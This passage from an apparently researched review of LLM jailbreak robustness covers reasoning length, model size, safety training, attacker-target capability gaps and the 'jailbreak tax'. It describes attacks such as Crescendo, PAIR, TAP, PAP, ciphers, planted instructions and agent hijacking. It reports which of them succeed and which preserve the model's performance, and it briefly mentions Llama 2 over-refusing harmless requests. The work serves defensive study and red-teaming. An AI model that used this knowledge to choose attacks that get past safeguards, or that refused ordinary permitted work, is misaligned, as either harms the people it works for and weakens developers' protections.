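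At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. They also found that attackers could induce a model to reason less, and that this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

### Length, and who can see the reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning length set between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. The prompt had told the models to ignore such instructions, so longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply that rule. Reasoning length made little difference on harmful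 requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, in which shorter reasoning was safer. But Wu and colleagues never went below 100 tokens, and on WildJailbreak the drop that Chen and colleagues found came almost entirely below 32 tokens. Whether a model starts reasoning at all may therefore matter more than how long it continues. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that activity at the very start of the reasoning strongly indicated whether a model would refuse, and that later passages of apparent deliberation had little influence.

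Longer reasoning carries an extra risk if users can read it or if the model can operate tools while it reasons, because a harmful passage or action then does damage even if the final answer is a refusal. This risk grows with the number of tokens, as it does with repeated attempts. If each token has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing such a failure, the chance of at least one is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but measured risk also rose with length. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. In a test with simulated tools, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe action at 100 tokens and about 87% of them at 8,000.

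### Rules to reason about

Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to resist an attack: the ability to tell the parts of its input apart, rules about what it may do, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Extra computation helps only with applying the rules.

This could explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI taught the o1 models its policies during safety training, and in one printed example the model begins its reasoning by planning an answer that complies with them. DeepSeek's small models learned to reason mostly from mathematics and code, so when they reasoned more, they mainly did more work on the user's problem. When In and colleagues left the step of judging harm out of their training examples, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7B model and from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8B model. *ThinkSafe*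 (2026) likewise found that Qwen3 models became less safe when their training examples of refusals contained no reasoning.

Still, a model can learn to refuse without learning to reason about safety. Another method tested by In and colleagues replaces the reasoning in refusals with a single fixed statement. It cut the 7B model's average rate of harmful answers from 82.2% to 6.8%, but the model's average score on mathematics and coding fell from 72.6% to 55.8%.

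In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the related hypothesis that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models whose training already covered similar attacks. They altered images to make three models produce a sentence the attacker chose, and then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, made little difference to the second, and did not help the least robust. These attacks change pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about conversations.

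The effect of reasoning on safety also depends on the kind of attack. Young suggests that studies in which reasoning made models less safe often used attacks designed to exploit the reasoning itself. That cannot fully explain the results, because the DeepSeek models also complied with plain harmful requests.

The results also don't divide neatly between open and commercial models. High reasoning effort made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b much better at resisting scattered requests, but reasoning made Alibaba's commercial model Qwen-Flash easier to manipulate. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on Qwen-Flash's reasoning raised the success rate of a simple planted instruction from 33% to 66% in banking tasks.

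### Newer models at different effort levels

*UtilityBench* (2026) tested four models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. It measures whether reasoning makes a model more willing to answer, though it is not a jailbreak test. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 61.3% of the answerable questions correctly and correctly declined 78.5% of the others. At low reasoning effort, the figures were 75.5% and 66.0%. The other models changed in the same directions, so reasoning made the models more competent but less likely to decline when they should.

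OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra also became easier to exploit at higher reasoning effort in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. No model in those tests refused anything, so the results cannot show how reasoning affects refusal. Neither study ran an escalation attack on a 2026 commercial model at several effort levels. Such a test would show more directly whether reasoning helps the model notice where a conversation is heading.

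## Safety training and the strength of the attacker

A more capable model might be harder to manipulate because it learns safety rules better from the same training, or because it can recognize manipulation by a less capable attacker. Either would raise r, the chance that a model refuses an attack it understands, in the formula u × (1 − r).

Suppose a publisher uses 50 sample conversations to train a chatbot not to give away the endings of its novels. A small model may learn only to refuse messages that contain the word "ending". A larger one may learn that the plot is secret, and also refuse to say which characters appear in the sequel. The larger model may notice when a clumsy reader is trying to get hints, but a cleverer reader might still get it to reveal the ending.

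### Model size without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of size from that of safety training. Earlier work at Anthropic had found larger models somewhat harder to attack, but it covered only three sizes. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

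In six of the seven tasks, the model sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, or positive and negative film reviews. In the seventh, it had to respond to harmful requests. A program added a string of 10 or 25 tokens to the text and tried different strings until the model made a mistake or the program ran out of attempts. Howe and colleagues counted only cases that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it already made did not count as successful attacks.

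Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

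On harmful requests, the Qwen2.5 models became steadily more robust as they got larger. Unlike the models in the sorting tasks, these had been through safety training at Alibaba, and Howe and colleagues believe this explains the difference. But they did not compare the same models with and without safety training on this task, and Alibaba may not have trained every size the same way.

These attacks used strings of tokens that can confuse a model even if it cannot follow a conversation or combine scattered information, the abilities that many-step attacks rely on. The results therefore show how size affects resistance when the attacker gains little from a more capable target, which is the situation most favourable to large models.

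### Training against the attacks

Howe and colleagues then trained the sorting models to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model to produce 200 new attacked examples, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. With further training, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

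Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. But they needed more computation in total, because the computation per example rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For example, if a model with 1 billion parameters needs 5,000 examples and one with 10 billion needs 1,000, the larger model needs twice as much computation (10 × 1,000 against 1 × 5,000). Training a larger model may still suit a developer who is short of good examples. Good examples of many-step attacks are likely to be scarce, since each one is a whole conversation.

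Earlier results are mixed on whether larger models learn defences more easily. Training on Red Queen conversations protected the largest Llama model best. But after training against prompt injection, the larger of two Llama models was still easier to attack with wording tuned to its internals. In Arora and colleagues' tests of in-context learning, larger models needed more fine-tuning than smaller ones.

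The training also had to match the attack fairly closely. When Howe and colleagues moved the string from the end of the text to about 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably. If moving a ten-token string is enough to defeat the training, resistance to such strings is weak evidence that a model would resist an escalating conversation. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained small chat models against a single-prompt attack, which left Crescendo nearly as successful as before.

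### When attacker and defender both spend more

An attacker can also respond to better training by trying harder. For each size of Pythia model, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task after different amounts of training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

attack computation = c × (training computation)^s,

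where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height.

If the slope s were 1, doubling the training would double the attacker's costs. The slope was below 1 for every model size tested. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's costs, and multiply it by 100 to raise them tenfold. If both sides doubled their spending, attacks would succeed more often.

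With the same amount of training computation, larger models forced the attacker to use more computation. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues in larger models. Their conclusion is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and from attacks that add a short string instead of holding a conversation.

The slope also does not show which side can afford to continue. A developer pays for the training once, while these attackers had to search again for each new text. However, part of the attacker's higher cost comes from running a larger model many times. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot pays the provider's price per message, which need not rise with the model's size.

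### The capability gap

The attacker in an escalating conversation is a person or another model, so the attacker's ability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were 22 open models, and the 29 targets also included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

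The researchers tested each pair on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using up to four attacks. PAIR rewrites a request after each failure, TAP does the same along several branches, and PAP rewords the request using persuasion techniques. These three send single messages, while Crescendo escalates over a conversation. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack for each pair.

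Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For each target, they looked at the highest success rate any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and quickly once the target scored higher. An S-shaped curve fitted this pattern well (R² = 0.83).

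To compare an attacker with a target, they converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted:

capability gap = log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score.

An attacker that scores 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41 and a target that scores 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the gap is about −0.98. A negative gap means the target is more capable. Log-odds stretch differences near the top of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75.

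For each target, they then fitted a straight line relating the gap to the log-odds of a successful attack:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = k × gap + b,

where S is the success rate. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages, because it flattens out near 0% and 100%. The median line, which leaves out four unusual targets, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Each additional unit of gap in the attacker's favour therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. The table gives the success rates that this line predicts for some invented pairs.

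| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.81 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.79 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 10% |

With the attacker fixed at 0.60, success falls from 65% to 2% as the target improves. But if attacker and target both improve from 0.60 to 0.80, the predicted rate stays at 31%. The curve supports the view that a stronger model is harder for a given attacker to manipulate, but attacks in general won't necessarily fail more often, because attackers can also switch to newer models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest their existing products whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

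### Capability or safety training?

The more capable targets may have been harder to attack because they had also had better safety training. They tend to be newer, and companies that can afford to build them can also afford to spend more on safety. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a test score is an imperfect measure of a model's defences. They suggest measuring the computation used for safety training instead, but developers rarely publish that figure.

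Four early Llama models show how much this can matter. Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2 were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the curve, so the R² of 0.83 describes only the other 25 targets. Panfilov and colleagues give two possible reasons for the robustness. Llama 2 sometimes refuses even harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

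Some of the targets had almost the same capability but very different resistance. Llama 3 8B scored 0.40 on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41, but only Llama 3 8B was an outlier. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B scored 0.26 and 0.27 and come from the same pretrained model, yet Vicuna is notably easier to attack. Safety training can evidently change a model's resistance a great deal with little effect on its general capability.

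This does not rule out a separate effect of capability. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for commercial reasoning models that were not used in the fit, which supports the theory. But the commercial models had also received their own safety training, so the prediction could be accurate even if capability only correlated with safety training and had no effect of its own.

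The size of the gap is uncertain too. Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models on MMLU-Pro without letting them write out their reasoning, but took the commercial models' scores from public sources. Several of those models reason before answering, which probably raised their scores. If reasoning would raise an attacker's score from 0.60 to 0.70, the attacker's gap to a target at 0.80 would shrink from −0.98 to −0.54.

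A smaller study found no clear relation between size and robustness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 fixed prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to resist better (the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64), but with only seven models the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

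In the same study, a judge that searched for refusal phrases put attack success at 16.8% on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap arose partly because the judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. A language model judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%, although Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked its verdicts against human ones. These later figures suggest that the two models resist fixed prompts about equally well, and that Llama 3's advantage may apply mainly to attackers that adapt.

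### The multi-turn attack on its own

Most of the evidence for the capability gap comes from single-message attacks. Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when each had about the same number of attempts. But Crescendo and PAP did better than PAIR and TAP on the more robust targets.

Panfilov and colleagues left Crescendo and PAP out of their tests on commercial models to save money. Almost every target that outscored the strongest attacker was a commercial model, so the steep part of the curve depends almost entirely on PAIR and TAP. If Crescendo works relatively well on robust models, leaving it out may have made the drop look steeper than it is.

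The result also suggests that testing many-step attacks with a weak attacker could make a target look safe when a better attacker would get through. The attacker has to interpret each answer and decide what to ask next, so a weak one may waste many of its turns. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4, then a very capable model, as the attacker.

Knowledge of people may matter more to an attacker than technical knowledge. Attack success correlated most strongly with MMLU-Pro scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with those in science and engineering. The correlations were high for nearly all subjects, because strong models do well in most of them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a good attacker may rely on persuasion, but they did not test this directly.

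### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to forecast how often people will succeed in manipulating future models. They assumed a human attacker is as capable as a model that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Such an attacker would succeed on 49% of requests when the target model scores 0.85, 31% when it scores 0.898 and 11% when it scores 0.95. If the forecast is right, people will gradually lose the ability to manipulate the best models, at least with attacks like these.

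The forecast depends on small differences near the top of one test's scale, where log-odds exaggerate them. The score of 0.898 for how well people attack models is also assumed, not measured. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a person can learn from one success and reuse the method on other requests. A person can also use a capable model as an assistant. Their framework would also not account for a weak model trained specifically to attack other models.

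Experts could still jailbreak a leading model in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined the launch version of Claude Fable. According to SC Media, the institute needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two days of testing, it had extended the method to harmful tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps.

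The longer time for multi-step tasks fits the idea that refusals compound over several steps. But two days is not much for a skilled team with a serious purpose. The figures cover only one model and one subject, so they do not show whether the effort required is rising from one model generation to the next. They also come from professional testers, and an ordinary user might need far longer or never succeed.

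Another group, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Claude Opus 4.8, protected by Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic said the attack targeted an earlier version of the safeguards and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly any request.

### Successive Claude releases

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that resistance declined from Claude Fable 5 to the newer Fable 5.1, which would not be expected if capability reliably made models harder to manipulate. The table shows separate results for the two attacks behind Franco's overall success rates.

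| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The largest change is in PAP, which rewords a request persuasively without using the target's answers. It worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Among prompts that got an answer, PAP succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's many empty answers do not explain the difference.

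Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a better attacker would have raised the success rate. As a rough estimate from their median line, the attacker's MMLU-Pro score would have had to improve by about as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.89 to explain the whole increase in PAP's success. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped PAP and TAP about equally, but TAP's success on answered prompts rose far less than PAP's. The change of attacker therefore probably explains only part of PAP's increase, unless the newer model was especially good at persuasion.

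The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges had to agree that an answer was harmful. Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two were enough, and Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three had to agree. Fable 5 did best at every threshold.

Resistance also improved on some subjects and declined on others. On cybersecurity requests, the attack success rate fell from 9.24% on Opus 4.8 to 0.28% on Fable 5, then rose slightly to 1.17% on Fable 5.1. On requests about crime and economic harm, attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, at 13.52%. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A general gain in understanding would probably improve resistance on most subjects. This uneven pattern looks more like the effect of changes in safety training, although Franco could not observe those changes.

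Neither attack is a many-step conversation. TAP uses feedback only to improve a single message. Just over half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds. A decline in resistance to persuasive wording could also matter in a conversation, but the study did not test this.

### Conversations in the developers' own tests

Developers publish some multi-turn results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. In some conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Opus 5 gave fewer bad or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of conversations about elections.

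The results for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, were similar. Anthropic found that it handled multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The second result fits Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 was weaker against single persuasive messages, since Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. It also suggests that a model can become less resistant to single messages without weakening as much over a conversation. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot improved the model's behaviour in both kinds of test.

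OpenAI reports a clearer improvement. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (2026), it writes that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer series of messages and actions. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks asking for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, by a factor of almost five. Astra's greater ability could have cancelled this out only if Sol could understand and carry out no more than about a fifth of the requests. That is unlikely for such a capable model, so these attacks almost certainly became less successful overall. The improvement may be smaller against new attacks, because developers often build such tests from jailbreaks they already know.

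OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, not to Astra's greater general capability. It also describes work on safeguards that take account of several conversations at once, which could help against decomposition attacks. For this pair of models, these results are strong evidence against the product version of the claim, but not against the causal version.

An outside comparison by the network company Cisco shows that a model can resist single-message attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 (24.68%) as on Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%).

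Extra attempts could explain some of the increase. If each attempt succeeded independently 2.74% of the time, at least one of ten would succeed about 24% of the time, which is close to the multi-turn rate for GPT-5.4. But a user who can send one message can usually send ten, so the multi-turn rate is the more realistic measure of risk.

Cisco also tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points. This resembles the difference between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking under TEMPEST, but here only the reasoning setting changed. For this model at least, the setting that improves its reasoning also made it much harder to manipulate.

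### Protection outside the model

A product can become harder to manipulate without any change to the model inside it. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier, a separate program that checks for harmful use, to Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, in more than 99% of cases. Blocking a known technique is easier than blocking new ones, and the figure does not show how the classifier performs on long conversations.

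According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two newest models are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone and Mythos only to organisations it has approved. If attempts to get harmful help in either field succeeded more often against Mythos, the safeguards would be the likely reason, because the two have the same capability.

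## How well a manipulated model still performs the task

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals and still produce a poor answer. The attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but the harm also depends on how good the resulting work is.

A bakery might tell its chatbot not to give out its bread recipe, and a customer might get around the rule by asking for the recipe in a made-up code. A weak model might misread the code and give the wrong amount of yeast, while a stronger one would read it easily and give the correct recipe. Both models would break the bakery's rule, but only the stronger one would give the customer a recipe that works.

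### The jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the loss in quality that a jailbreak causes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *The Jailbreak Tax* and proposed a way to measure it. Dangerous answers are hard to grade because it takes an expert to tell a good one from a bad one. Researchers also need to know how well the model would have done without the jailbreak, which they can't measure if it refuses to answer.

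Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They defined the tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

Normal accuracy is the model's score before the researchers taught it to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy is its score on only the questions that the jailbreak got it to answer, so the tax does not count refusals as wrong answers.

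Attacks varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, leaving the model with about 8% of the problems right. Many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy, but it got the same model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across attacks, the success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

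Countermanding the instruction to refuse restored the models' full accuracy, so teaching them to refuse had not itself made them worse at the task. Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when the refusals came from a commercial model's own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded arithmetic problems to sound harmful, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Some jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with equally odd but harmless rewordings.

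In these tests, manipulation reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 405B about as much as that of the 8B and 70B models. The reduction did not consistently grow as the mathematics got harder.

### Safety arguments that counted on it

If jailbroken models do poor work, a developer can tolerate a few successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relied mainly on making jailbreaks rare and fixing them quickly, and counted the lower quality of jailbroken models' work as a further reduction in risk.

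In a public contest to get past an early version of Anthropic's safeguards, only four people obtained acceptable answers to all eight harmful questions. Across the eight questions, graders found an average of 4.8 important details in the jailbroken answers, compared with 7.0 in answers from a model without safeguards. However, contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to improve it. On one question, the jailbroken answers were slightly better than the unrestricted model's.

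Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to plan a dangerous biological task. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would reduce performance as much.

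Another proposed safety argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), makes the more cautious assumption that once the safeguards fail, the model is as useful to an attacker as it was before the developer added them.

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks reduced performance much less. Anthropic considered this variation worrying because attackers can look for the methods that reduce performance least.

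### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

A year after its safeguards report, Anthropic published much stronger evidence against relying on the tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice science exams, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

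The loss in score can be absolute or relative. A model that falls from 50% to 40% loses 10 percentage points, or 20% of its original score. A model that falls from 90% to 80% also loses 10 points, but only 11% of its original score. The table shows averages over the five tests. The relative losses are averages of the relative loss on each test, so they differ slightly from what you would calculate from the other columns.

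| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbroken | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

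The performance loss shrinks at every step, by either measure. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort scored higher with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. The strongest attack in the study lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only about 2%.

Raw scores understate the weaker models' losses because they include correct guesses. On the biosecurity test, Haiku's score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Haiku lost 47% of its advantage over guessing, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 3%.

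The last two rows of the table compare the same model at different levels of effort, so a difference in safety training cannot explain the improvement. On four of the five tests, extra effort cut the average relative loss from 9.9% to 3.5%, but on the fifth, which covers long laboratory procedures, the loss rose from 17.3% to 24.5%. The attacker still got better answers on that test, because extra effort raised the score with a jailbreak from 62.7% to 73.2%, but it raised the score without one by more, from 75.8% to 97.0%.

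### Why stronger models lose less

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, which disguise a request by writing it in code. A model that can't decode the question can't answer it well. Zhu and colleagues checked three models' written answers on GPQA Diamond and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. For ciphers, decoding is part of u in the formula u × (1 − r), so greater capability removes an obstacle for the attacker.

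*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when testing three sizes of Llama 3.1 with disguised requests. The larger models were better at following the requests and less safe.

The loss also grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added (rank correlation 0.69). The pattern held within the ciphers and within the other jailbreaks, so a difference between the two groups does not fully explain it.

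Jailbroken models lost more of their score on tests that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test needs by comparing the models' scores when they answered at once and when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 point on the biosecurity test, where jailbroken models lost an average of 12.0% of their score, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, where they lost an average of 21.8%. The researchers suggest that following a complicated jailbreak and solving the problem compete for the same capacity, but they did not test this. The link to reasoning is tentative because there were only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

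These results conflict with those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found no benefit from larger models and no greater loss on harder tasks. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a model that is capable enough can recover it. When another model rewrites a request, it may drop or distort something that no target model can restore. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may not always have followed that instruction.

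### From test questions to long tasks

Zhu and colleagues' study provides little direct evidence about many-step manipulation, because none of the 28 jailbreaks was a long conversation that adapted to the model's answers. An escalation attack uses mostly ordinary language, so it may reduce performance less than a cipher does, but it can steer the model towards a vaguer version of the task. All the models came from Anthropic, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The study measured answer quality separately from whether a jailbreak succeeded, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current safeguards.

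Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues used nine of the jailbreaks on an AI agent doing open-ended biology research with software tools. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, so refusals should have had little effect on its score. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With one, it lost an average of 40% of that score, ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The same model had lost between 8% and 15% on the multiple-choice questions.

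The 40% figure could be too high for a real attack, because the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a jailbreak designed for agents might preserve more of the model's ability. It could also be too low. The agent was supposed to keep its work in code, but with every cipher it used plain text for at least part of the task, which a monitor would probably have noticed. Staying in code throughout might have reduced its performance further.

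In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents with tools against an adaptive multi-turn attack, which is closer to the attacks this report covers. They used 44 harmful scenarios, each in four wordings. They recorded whether the agent completed every stage of the attacker's plan and separately scored its work out of 100, using checks such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next averaged 35.1 when it received the whole task in one message and 72.7 under the multi-turn attack, which allowed up to ten plans.

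An average score of 72.7 means the agent often did most of the harmful task, so manipulation over many turns does not necessarily make it perform badly. But refusals also lower the score, so it reflects willingness as well as quality. Measuring how much manipulation reduces performance would require the agent's score on equally long harmless tasks, or on the same tasks with its refusals removed.

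An attack that works well in chat may also achieve little against an agent. X-Teaming was one of the two most successful attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests of chat models, but against Qwen3-Next with tools it scored 27.0, less than the single message did. Talokar and colleagues' attack scored 67.8 with the same limit of five plans.

Expert testers have found jailbreaks that seem to do little harm to a model's performance, even on long tasks. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, describes jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found before the model's release. They worked during long cybersecurity tasks and appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability. OpenAI says it has since blocked these particular attacks. The institute's testers built them for this kind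 of task, which may be why they reduced performance less than the adapted jailbreaks in Anthropic's experiment.

Even a jailbreak that doesn't reduce a model's performance can't make the model do more than it is capable of. OpenAI reports that in its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Stronger models can do more, but they don't always do so in practice. In DECOMPBENCH, the most advanced agents completed fewer split tasks than cheaper ones.

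### Fewer successes, better answers

A rough measure of the harm an attack can be expected to do combines success and quality:

expected harm = chance of success × quality of the result.

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 40% of the time against an older model, and the manipulated model's work scores 0.3 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of 0.12. Against a newer model, the attack succeeds only 20% of the time, but the quality is 0.9, so the expected harm is 0.18. The newer model is harder to manipulate, yet the average attempt does 50% more harm.

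Repeated attempts widen the gap in expected harm between the older and newer models. If the attacker makes up to five independent attempts and stops at the first success, the expected harm is about 0.28 for the older model and 0.61 for the newer one. The gap also widens if poor work is useless, for example when one wrong step ruins a whole plan.

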